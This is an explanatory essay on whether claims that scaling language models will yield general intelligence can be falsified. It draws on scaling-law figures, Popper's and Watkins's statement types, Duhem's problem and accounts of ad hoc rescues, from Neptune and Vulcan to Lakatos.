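# The "not enough scale yet" defence and unfalsifiable scaling claims

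## What is the "not enough scale yet" reply?

The "not enough scale yet" reply is a defence of the view that AI models will reach general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do whatever intellectual work a person can do) once developers make them large enough. When a critic points to something a model gets wrong, the defender answers that the model was too small, or that some detail of its construction hid what it could do, and that a later model will get it right. Defenders have sometimes been right. But many versions of the view include no size by which models should succeed, so it is hard to say what result would show the view to be wrong.

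Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its vocabulary and much of its authority come from measurements that researchers at the AI company OpenAI published in 2020.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are random when training starts. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A learning algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. This repeats over billions of tokens. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example "the cat jumped on the", where the earlier words narrow down the next one. Ordinary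 text contains both the earlier words and the correct next word, so nobody has to label anything.

Loss is the model's average error on text that the developers kept out of training, so that memorizing does not help. For language models the usual measure is cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$. With a natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A loss of zero would mean complete certainty about every token, and always the right one. A loss of 1.73 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens, since $e^{1.73} \approx 5.6$.

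"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that started the modern debate, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the customary unit, which is the number of operations a machine doing $10^{15}$ a second completes in a day.

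### The fitted curve

A power law is a relation of the form $y = ax^k$, with $a$ and $k$ constant. The area of a square is a power law of its side, with $k = 2$. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power law of parameters, of data and of compute, provided that neither of the other two was the bottleneck. If the parameters grow while the data stay fixed, returns diminish. Brown and colleagues then carried the compute trend two orders of magnitude further with GPT-3 and saw only a slight departure from it, if any. The essayist Gwern quotes the resulting curve in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020):

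$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

with $C$ in petaflop/s-days. Putting in 3,640 gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times the compute gives 1.55, a hundred times gives 1.39, and a thousand times gives 1.24. So each tenfold increase takes about a tenth off the loss, and halving it would take nearly two million times the compute. The improvement is steady and very expensive.

A formula like this is called a scaling law, but the word "law" overstates what the fit establishes. Taken literally, the GPT-3 curve heads towards zero loss, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must flatten before it gets there. The textbook definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a constant, the minimum that loss approaches however large the model grows. It also treats the law as a local empirical model that is good over the range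 where it has been fitted. Researchers also have no settled explanation for the curve's shape, a question that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls unresolved.

People close to the field differ on how much scaling resembles a physical law. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant in a workshop on GPT-3 said the growth of abilities with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are not physical laws but only empirical observations, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production.

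### From the curve to a hypothesis about intelligence

The equation doesn't refer to intelligence, so getting from falling loss to a thinking machine requires a further argument. Gwern sets out the best-known one. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. The remaining errors are in passages where the next word depends on something harder, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. These cases are rare, and each adds almost nothing to the average loss. But according to the argument, a model could only eliminate all of these errors by working out causes, motives and facts as a person does, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it.

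This argument alone did not persuade Gwern. He described it as "admitting neither confutation nor conviction" and listed ways it could fail in practice: the necessary text might not exist, the models might be too small by an absurd factor, or the architecture might be wrong. GPT-3 persuaded him because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training, although nobody had designed it to do so.

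He then stated the scaling hypothesis in its strongest form. Intelligence, on this view, is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale that was "(currently) unreachable". The hypothesis drew support from the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton had described in 2019. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarize him, seventy years of AI research show that general methods of learning and search, given growing compute, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of the task. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

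Gwern left the size open by writing "currently", though he gave some numbers elsewhere in the essay. Judging the graphs by eye, he expected models to solve WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. In a footnote, he estimated that matching human prediction of text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, an extrapolation he called irresponsible. But when he asked what abilities a model with a loss of 1.24 would have, he answered that he didn't know and that, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. He added that by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say on record which missing abilities would appear at which size.

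The curve gives a loss for each amount of compute, but there is no comparable curve for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. The rest of the dispute depends on this gap.

### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Writers on both sides distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one, but they do not all define them the same way. Gwern's weak hypothesis describes a research strategy that he attributed to DeepMind. It holds that general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers must discover piece by piece, roughly as one might copy a brain module by module, and then scale up. His strong hypothesis is that one scalable architecture is enough, and that sophisticated behaviour will emerge as it grows.

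Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the weak and strong versions differently from Gwern. Their weak version is only the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute, and their strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls. Someone can accept their weak version and have no opinion about machine intelligence, which is not true of Gwern's. Their usage is more helpful for asking what the evidence supports, because it separates what researchers have measured from what they infer. From here on, "weak version" means the claim about loss, and "strong version" means the claim about abilities, up to and including general intelligence.

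Confusing the weak and strong versions makes the strong one look better tested than it is. GPT-3's loss fell on the predicted curve, which supported the weak version. Whether it also supported the strong version depends on how well loss predicts ability, which critics disputed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2022 that predicting words in a sentence is different from the deep comprehension that real AI would need.

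### The reply at work

Gwern's account of GPT-3 contains most of the excuses that defenders still use. He wrote that the model's test scores were "sabotaged by bad prompts & data tokenization problems", especially in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and that its training data were a "single impoverished modality", text scraped from web pages. He meant these points as praise, since a model that did this well with such handicaps suggested that a later one should do much better, but they also serve to explain away whatever GPT-3 got wrong.

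Some of the excuses had better support than others. On tokenization, Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 receives text in chunks (produced by byte-pair encoding), so tasks about single letters or digits are harder than they look. He reported that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition. That is real evidence, because only the format changed and the model stayed the same size. On prompting, he relied on the principle that sampling text from a model can show that it has some knowledge but never that it lacks it. The principle is logically sound, but without a limit on how long one may search for a better prompt, it would excuse any failure. He offered no test comparable to the commas for the complaint about poor data.

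The appeal to size was more than a dodge, because scaling had just produced a large gain on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had noted that doubling model size improved LAMBADA results by only 1.5%, and had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. Brown and colleagues then reported that GPT-3, a larger model, scored 76%, eight points above the previous record. With a fill-in-the-blank prompt and several examples, it reached 86%. The same prompt format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, so the improvement to 86% depended on both size and prompting. GPT-3 still struggled on other tests, including ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC.

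*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) gives a later example of the reply, with less evidence to support it. It stages a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic says that Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 and scored about the same on standard tests. The believer finds it more plausible that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms, and adds that the world could afford to scale GPT-4 up another ten-thousandfold. He may be right about Google, but he gives no measurement of either company's algorithms.

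Stripped of its particulars, the exchange has four steps:

1. Someone predicts that larger models of a certain kind will gain some ability.
2. A larger model arrives and does not show it.
3. The defender keeps the prediction and blames either the model's size or an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further assumption that the prediction needed before anyone could test it. "The tokenizer does not hide the digits" is one, and "Google's methods are as good as OpenAI's" is another.
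4. The defender appeals to a later run, bigger or better built, that will show the ability.

Philosophers of science would call the third step a rescue, which isn't improper in itself, since experiments do go wrong for mundane reasons. Whether evidence can count against the claim depends largely on how the fourth step is worded. Patel, writing in his own voice, gives one open-ended example and one with a date. He thinks it "pretty clear that some amount of scaling can get us to transformative AI". This doesn't specify an amount, so one more failed model wouldn't count against it. He also puts a 70% probability on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together producing general intelligence by 2040. This forecast is much looser about method, but people will be able to check it in 2041.

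### Who relies on it

The strong version has always been more than a philosophical position. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a critical paper, describes it as the working assumption of the past decade's dominant AI research programme, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". In 2020, Gwern saw OpenAI as making a startup's bet that the hypothesis was true, having changed its corporate form to raise money for the necessary compute.

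Some researchers and executives have put the claim bluntly. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who announced in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He also quotes Elon Musk's 2024 projection of an AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus is a committed opponent who chose these quotes to make a point, but comparing them is useful because Musk gave a date, while de Freitas specified neither a date nor a size.

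Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own guidance and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Not all of that is a bet on the strong version, because data centres also run today's models for paying customers and would keep some of their value if abilities stopped improving. Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive depend more on continued scaling. Patel expects powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if scaling keeps working, and expects it to take far longer and be harder to achieve if it does not.

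## Why can no failed run refute an open-ended scaling claim?

Someone who believes that size will cure every failure of a language model is committed to roughly this: for every task, there is some scale at which a model solves it. In logical notation,

$$\forall t\;\exists s\;\;\mathrm{Solves}(s,t)$$

Here $t$ stands for a task and $s$ for a scale (say, an amount of training compute), $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is at least one". A failed run is an observation about one scale and one task: a model at $s_0$ did not solve $t_0$. That is compatible with the formula, which contains nothing about $s_0$ in particular. Contradicting it would take a task that no model solves at any scale,

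$$\exists t\;\forall s\;\;\neg\mathrm{Solves}(s,t)$$

and nobody can train a model at every scale. If every model up to $10^{26}$ operations fails, the believer still has all the sizes above $10^{26}$, and the same will be true after any number of further failures.

Patel's remark that some amount of scaling can produce transformative AI has a simpler form, "there is a sufficient scale", with no "for every task" before it. Believers in general intelligence need this simpler form too, because the task-by-task formula doesn't guarantee that one model can do everything. If tasks get harder without limit, each could have a sufficient scale even though no single scale is enough for all of them.

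### White ravens and undiscovered solvents

Patel's remark is what Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called a purely existential statement. One of his examples is "there are white ravens". A single white raven would prove it, but no observation could contradict it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to establish that there are none. Laws of nature, by contrast, can be refuted but not proved. The conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", so one working machine would refute it, but no number of failed attempts to build one could prove it. Popper counted a statement as empirical science only if some observation could refute it, so he classed purely existential statements as metaphysical, by which he meant untestable rather than meaningless.

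Popper made an exception for existential statements that belong to a larger theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. They then knew what to look for, and they found hafnium. The scaling curve doesn't provide similar guidance for finding general intelligence, because it predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do.

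"For every task there is a scale" is harder still to test. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called statements of this shape "all-and-some" statements. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". If a lump of something refuses to dissolve in everything the chemist has, a solvent may still turn up tomorrow. And if a thousand substances dissolve, the thousand-and-first may not. Observation can therefore neither refute the statement nor prove it. Watkins sorted statements into four kinds by what observation can do to them, and scaling claims come in all four:

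| Kind of statement | Everyday example | Scaling example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, within stated limits | There is a man in my room | One of the models this laboratory trains this year will pass this test | Yes | Yes |
| Universal | All ravens are black | Every model above $10^{26}$ operations, built to this recipe, passes this test | No | Yes |
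| Purely existential | There are white ravens | Some amount of scaling produces transformative AI | Yes | No |
| All-and-some | Every substance has a solvent | For every task there is a scale at which a model solves it | No | No |

Hempel thought that observations could count against the solvent statement. In a letter to Watkins, he suggested testing "this substance is insoluble" as a series of smaller claims, one for each solvent. Watkins replied that the smaller claims have the same difficulty. A lump of sugar that fails to dissolve in one glass of water does not show that sugar is insoluble in water. Similarly, a failure at $10^{26}$ operations doesn't establish that a model of that size lacks the ability, since another prompt might have brought it out. It also leaves all larger sizes untried.

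Hempel replied in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958) that Watkins's arguments gave no sound basis for his conclusion. They disagree partly about whether evidence must contradict a statement to count against it. A long series of failures could make a reasonable person less confident that a solvent exists without contradicting the statement that one does. But the person would need some view about where the solvent, or the scale, was likely to be.

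Watkins himself uses the example of a mermaid to show why limits matter. If a mermaid exists in a region that a searcher can cover completely, the searcher is certain to see her. If the searcher can cover only a random tenth of the region, the chance is one in ten. The chance shrinks as the region grows, and if the region has no boundary, the claim that she exists gives the searcher no reason to expect to see her. Similarly, suppose a believer expects an ability to appear somewhere in the next ten tenfold increases of compute, each equally likely, and a laboratory can afford only one of them. The laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the ability. If the believer sets no limit on the number of increases, the laboratory can't calculate a chance.

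The open-ended claim still has content. Watkins insisted that all-and-some statements are true or false, and that they rule something out. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with "gold has never been observed to dissolve" but not with "gold is insoluble". Similarly, the scaling claim conflicts with "no model of this architecture can do this task at any size". No list of failures could refute the scaling claim, but researchers could reject it if a theory of why models fail, perhaps a proof about the architecture, gave them good independent grounds for a law like that.

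Watkins also thought that pig-headedness about such beliefs was sometimes more fruitful for science than giving up sensibly. A man looking for a cure can test the hypothesis that one is discoverable within, say, three years of hard research. If he carries on whatever happens, the existence of a cure has become an article of faith for him. OpenAI's early bet on scale could be a case of fruitful pig-headedness. The chance that persistence will be fruitful is a reason to fund the search, but it has no bearing on whether the cure exists.

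### A test hits more than one assumption

Suppose the believer does name a scale. A failure is still ambiguous, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. A theory $T$ rarely predicts anything by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$, and only together do they yield a prediction $P$:

$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow P$$

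If $P$ turns out false, it follows only that at least one item in the bracket is false. Duhem wrote, in a passage Watkins quotes, that where the error lies "is just what it does not tell us".

Suppose a model fails a mathematics test it was predicted to pass. The prediction assumed that the training run had no bugs, that the tokenizer represented digits in a usable form, that the prompt made the task clear, and that the answer key was right. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists wrong answers in the key among the ways standard tests mislead, along with large swings in score when somebody paraphrases a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem. The errors can also favour the model, for instance when it has memorized test questions from its training text.

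Duhem's problem remains even when a scaling claim names a size. The claim's defenders can no longer reply that the model was "still too small", but they can still blame the tokenizer or the prompt. The problem is not specific to AI research, since Duhem was writing about physics. Physicists deal with it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, as Gwern did for GPT-3's addition by putting commas in the numbers. An assumption that nobody can test separately protects the theory from refutation, as an unnamed scale does.

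### Falsifiable but uninteresting

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply this kind of reasoning to scaling. They find the weak version of the scaling claim easy to falsify, since it would be wrong if loss stopped falling as compute grew. But they call it uninteresting, since people care about loss mainly because they think it is related to ability.

Calling the weak version "uninteresting" is too strong outside the debate about intelligence, since Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves describe how engineers use the curves to choose a design on small models before paying for a large one. And the weak version is "easy to falsify" only if it gives numbers. They state it with an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35 in size, and elsewhere report a range of 0.07 to 0.35 from earlier experiments. The GPT-3 curve has an exponent of 0.048, which is outside both ranges, so their version, read literally, had already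 failed in 2020, on a result that most people took as its triumph. It is sensible to reply that the range was too narrow and that loss still follows a power law, only a slower one. But that reply revises the claim, and we can tell only because they had given figures.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to the strong version starts from how researchers define an emergent ability. They quote Wei and colleagues (2022), who count an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Examples from LaMDA, a Google language model, include following a logical argument and understanding figures of speech. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think this definition is too broad, because children babble before they talk, and by this standard nearly every human ability is emergent. They prefer two criteria from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023): the ability must appear sharply,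 going from almost nothing to near its maximum, and it must not be easy to predict when it will appear.

If emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition, a hypothesis that they will arrive with scale cannot specify which ones will appear or at what model size. The hypothesis is then only that larger models may gain new abilities, and no run can contradict that. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also treat abilities as emergent. Those researchers start with abilities that people are known to have, such as using words or making decisions, and propose mechanisms for them, so experiments can show that a mechanism is wrong.

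### Is emergence real, and can anyone forecast it?

The argument is only as strong as that definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues offered their criteria on the way to a sceptical conclusion. They argued that the sharp jumps are mostly a product of how researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a ten-token answer, and the test gives a mark only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets the mark with probability $p^{10}$:

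| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The left-hand column improves gradually, while the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of the GPT models. The jumps disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to reach the right answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

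Rushing and Gomez-Lavin present this as a further criticism of the strong version, but it undercuts their main criticism. If the jumps come from the scoring, the abilities themselves are not unpredictable, and a defender can drop unpredictability from the hypothesis. Gwern's formulation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* never included it, and he treated the lack of quantitative forecasts as a gap in the field's knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues' result suggests that researchers could start to fill this gap by measuring something that changes smoothly in small models and extrapolating from it.

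The table also shows why this remains difficult. A forecaster who expects a per-token figure of 0.90 when the truth is 0.95 is off by only 0.05, but will predict that the model gets about a third of the sums right when it gets 60%. A short edit distance doesn't help a customer who needs correct sums, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

Some researchers have made forecasts of this kind. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI used results from much smaller models to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would, and used the results to estimate when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning. Forecasts like these can turn out to be wrong,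 so claims that link size to ability can be testable. But each of these forecasts concerns a particular task with a known score, not general intelligence.

More recent work tries to predict scores on tests the forecaster has not used. Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that reduces a model's results on many tests to a few capability scores, then uses those to predict its performance on a new task. He found that size accounts for so much of the variation between models that the main capability score is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. The models of human intelligence that psychologists have applied to AI have the same flaw. This is a problem for the strong version, because a measure of "general ability" that really measures size will rise with size regardless of what the models can do. Kearns's own model separates size from ability, and on results from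 a public leaderboard it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. However, predictions across tests are easier to check than predictions about models nobody has built.

When a scaling claim about a single task is untestable, the fault is in its wording, since anyone who wants a testable claim can name a size and a score. Rewording is not enough for a claim about general intelligence, because people disagree about what would count as having it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite the IQ scores that commentators have assigned to chatbots. People who do well on one reasoning task tend to do well on others, which is the reason for thinking that an IQ test measures one underlying thing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that the models' results lack this pattern, so the scores have no clear meaning. Until defenders settle on a test, "scaling leads to general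 intelligence" has neither a definite task nor a definite size.

### Success in the limit

People who take scaling seriously have raised the same worry. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern compared the argument that perfect text prediction requires understanding, which he had found unconvincing before GPT-3, to a magic trick. Computer scientists already had algorithms, such as AIXI, that solve the whole problem of intelligence in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. The text prediction argument might be correct in theory and just as impractical.

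nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger better known as nostalgebraist, isolates the step where this matters. The enthusiast's argument has four parts:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
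4. Models become noticeably smarter fast enough, as loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

nost accepts the first three and doubts the fourth. The first three could all be true whether a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute or $10^{100}$ times. Only in the former case do they tell anyone what to expect from the next model. There is a worse possibility too. The important abilities might all depend on the last sliver of loss, a difference so small that no test set of ordinary size could distinguish it from noise. Then the loss curve could go exactly as predicted for decades while the models gained nothing that anyone cared about.

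The usual evidence for the fourth part was that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nost thought this was less clear than it seemed. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model roughly 500 times smaller. GPT-3 worked from a handful of examples in its prompt, while researchers had trained BERT-Large further on each task. The two models did about equally well on most of the tasks. The comparison is uneven, since BERT-Large generally had more examples to learn from, but it suggests that some of the improvement with size came from larger models being better at guessing what the prompt was asking for. If so, a rising score overstates the gain in ability, and a failure can likewise understate what a model can do.

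nost published the post as an abandoned draft and no longer stood by all of it. Its forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning has aged badly, although the models that overturned it differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. The objection to the fourth part doesn't depend on the forecast. Anyone who argues from what happens in the limit still has to say how far away the limit is.

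### A version that can fail

To see what it takes, start from "larger models will master common-sense reasoning", which no result could contradict. Gwern's guess that tests like WinoGrande would fall by ten trillion parameters is already much better, since it has a task and a size. But "fall" has no threshold, and a model could reach ten trillion parameters with too little training text to make use of them. A fully specified version might go like this:

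> Models built exactly as GPT-3 was, with parameters and training text growing in the same proportion, will answer at least 85% of a new set of WinoGrande-style questions correctly at 1.75 trillion parameters, and at least 95% at ten trillion.

The percentages are only illustrative. What matters is that each addition turns some outcome that a defender could have explained away into a failure:

| What the claim now fixes | Outcome that now counts as a failure |
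|---|---|
| Task: two-choice questions of the WinoGrande type, written after the training text was collected | Wrong answers on these questions, even if the model shows common sense elsewhere. Memorized answers can no longer produce a false success. |
| Metric: the share answered correctly, with a threshold | A score of 88% at the largest size, even though it is a record |
| Quantity scaled: parameters and training text together | A miss by a model with ten trillion parameters and text to match. "It had too little data for its size" is no longer available. |
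| Range: up to ten trillion parameters, with a checkpoint on the way | A miss at ten trillion, whatever might happen at a hundred trillion, and an early miss at 1.75 trillion |
| Recipe: GPT-3's architecture, tokenizer, data mix and training objective, with no post-training | A miss by this recipe, even if a differently built model of the same size succeeds |
| Excuses: a documented hardware or software fault, or an error in the answer key that reviewers found without seeing the model's answers | A miss blamed on anything else, including the prompt, if the testers chose five prompts beforehand and counted the best |

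The last row addresses Duhem's problem. The auxiliary assumptions remain, but the defender must say beforehand which of them are open to doubt and what evidence would show that one had failed. Popper similarly wrote that a severe test needs a theory definite enough to stop anyone smuggling in new assumptions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration as a practical way to do this, with researchers publishing their predictions and methods of analysis before they run the experiment.

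Fixing the quantities also lets us distinguish the weak version from the strong one. A model with ten trillion parameters would have about 57 times as many as GPT-3. Training it on 57 times as much text, about 17 trillion tokens, would take around $10^{27}$ operations, some 3,300 times as many as GPT-3 took. If the GPT-3 curve held at that scale, the loss would be about 1.18. A model that reached 1.18 and scored 70% on the questions would confirm the weak version and refute this instance of the strong one. If the loss stuck at 1.5 with no fault in the run, the weak version would have failed over that range, and the score would be little evidence of what a model with a loss of 1.18 could do.

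A run of that size is enormously expensive, and no company has much reason to spend the money on a recipe from 2020. The checkpoint is useful because it needs only a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and a miss there is enough to refute the claim as written. The believer could then write a new version specifying a hundred trillion parameters, and the original, open-ended belief would still not be refuted, but the new version would be a different prediction, made by someone whose last one had failed.

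## When is a rescue ad hoc?

### Neptune and Vulcan

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that it did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept Newton's theory and proposed that the list of known planets was incomplete. They calculated that the pull of one unseen planet would account for the irregularities. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, with a telescope a year later.

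Le Verrier used the same method on Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the excess. As Gershman recounts in *How to never be wrong* (2018), many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it does not. Einstein's general relativity later accounted precisely for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

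Both times, Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew every planet that mattered. He had at least as much reason to propose Vulcan as Neptune, and arguably more, since the method had just worked. A ban on rescues would have ruled out the proposal that led to Neptune's discovery, but if rescues were always acceptable, Mercury's orbit could never have counted against Newton's theory.

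Duhem pointed out that a failed test does not show which assumption is at fault, so both options remain logically possible. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan objects to arguments that stop there, because a logically possible option can still be unreasonable. Philosophers call the unreasonable rescues ad hoc, meaning roughly that they have nothing in their favour except that they save the theory. They disagree about what else would count in a rescue's favour.

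### Can anyone test the rescue separately?

Popper judged a rescue by whether it makes the theory harder to refute. If the new assumption explains the awkward result and implies nothing else, it removes one way to refute the theory without adding another. Proposing Neptune did add one, because astronomers could look where the calculation placed the planet and might have found nothing there. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, quotes Popper's later definition of ad hoc explanations as those "which are not independently testable".

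Popper's example in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* came from the physics of light. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. If so, the Earth's motion through it should have made light seem faster in some directions than in others, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion, by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial".

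The contraction hypothesis was a bad example of an untestable rescue. As Schindler recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it had a testable consequence. An ether with contraction predicts a different result from an ether without it when an experiment tests the effect of the apparatus's speed as well as its orientation. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already tested this, and the prediction failed. Popper conceded the point but still held that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity and so more ad hoc.

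Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that an ad hoc hypothesis can have consequences of its own but lacks evidence for them, either because nobody has checked them or because somebody has and they were false. This has become the most popular view among philosophers, and it is stricter than Popper's. For example, one excuse for GPT-3's poor addition was that its tokenizer obscured the digits. This excuse met Popper's standard as soon as someone proposed it, because anyone with access to the model could test it by changing the format of the numbers. It remained ad hoc by Grünbaum's standard until Gwern reported that adding commas to the numbers helped.

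### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who set out to improve on Popper, judged rescues as part of a longer series. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. In Buchholz and Raidl's summary of his test (*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2022), an adjustment is acceptable if the theory then explains more than before, and unacceptable if it only reinterprets words to make the contradiction disappear. A programme is progressive while its adjustments keep producing new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when its members only patch it after each failure.

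Schindler credits Lakatos with a list of three ways an adjustment can fall short. Elie Zahar used the list in 1973 to compare Lorentz's programme with Einstein's.

| What is wrong with the adjustment | An example from scaling |
|---|---|
| It makes no new prediction. | "The model was too small", with no size at which it would succeed |
| It makes new predictions, but none has come true. | "The tokenizer obscures the digits", if separating the digits had made no difference |
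| It does not come from the programme's own way of solving problems. | A hand-written arithmetic module attached to a language model |

The arithmetic module might work very well, and its designers might predict exactly how well. But it is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson", so its success would be evidence for a rival programme.

Lakatos's standard is better at judging a programme afterwards than during a dispute. While astronomers were still reporting sightings of Vulcan, Le Verrier's adjustment seemed to have made a successful new prediction. A careless test today can likewise make a scaling enthusiast's rescue look confirmed. It is also unclear what belongs in the scaling programme's hard core. Some descriptions of the programme allow changes to the architecture, so it is hard to say whether a new architecture would adjust the programme or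 replace it.

### Does the rescue follow from the theory's own reasons?

The philosopher Jarrett Leplin pointed out a problem with defining ad hoc as lacking independent evidence. Before the telescope found Neptune, the only evidence for it was the orbit of Uranus, yet there is no sign that astronomers of the time thought the proposal improper. Gershman calls Neptune a classic ad hoc hypothesis, but he means only that it was an unconfirmed assumption designed to fit a bad result. That describes why Le Verrier and Adams proposed the planet but leaves open whether they had other grounds for believing in it.

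Leplin's 1975 account lists a dozen conditions that a hypothesis must meet to count as ad hoc. One is that the theory faces other problems related to the one the hypothesis is supposed to solve. Schindler thinks this condition excludes too much, since defenders could patch a theory in an ad hoc way even if only a single result conflicted with it.

Schindler also argues that a rescue can be ad hoc even when it has independent evidence. His example is creationists who explain awkward fossils as God's writing in the rocks. If they apply this explanation to all fossils, every newly discovered fossil fits it, which looks like independent support, but the explanation is still ad hoc. One possible reply, which Schindler partly accepts, is that more fossils are only more of the same evidence. Similarly, someone who blames every failure on poor data does not gain support each time a model fails again.

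His better example is the Higgs mechanism, the part of particle physics that accounts for the masses of particles. Physicists had complained that it was ad hoc, partly because they had to measure the individual masses and insert them by hand. Experimenters then found the Higgs particle, and most physicists accepted the mechanism as real without withdrawing the complaints.

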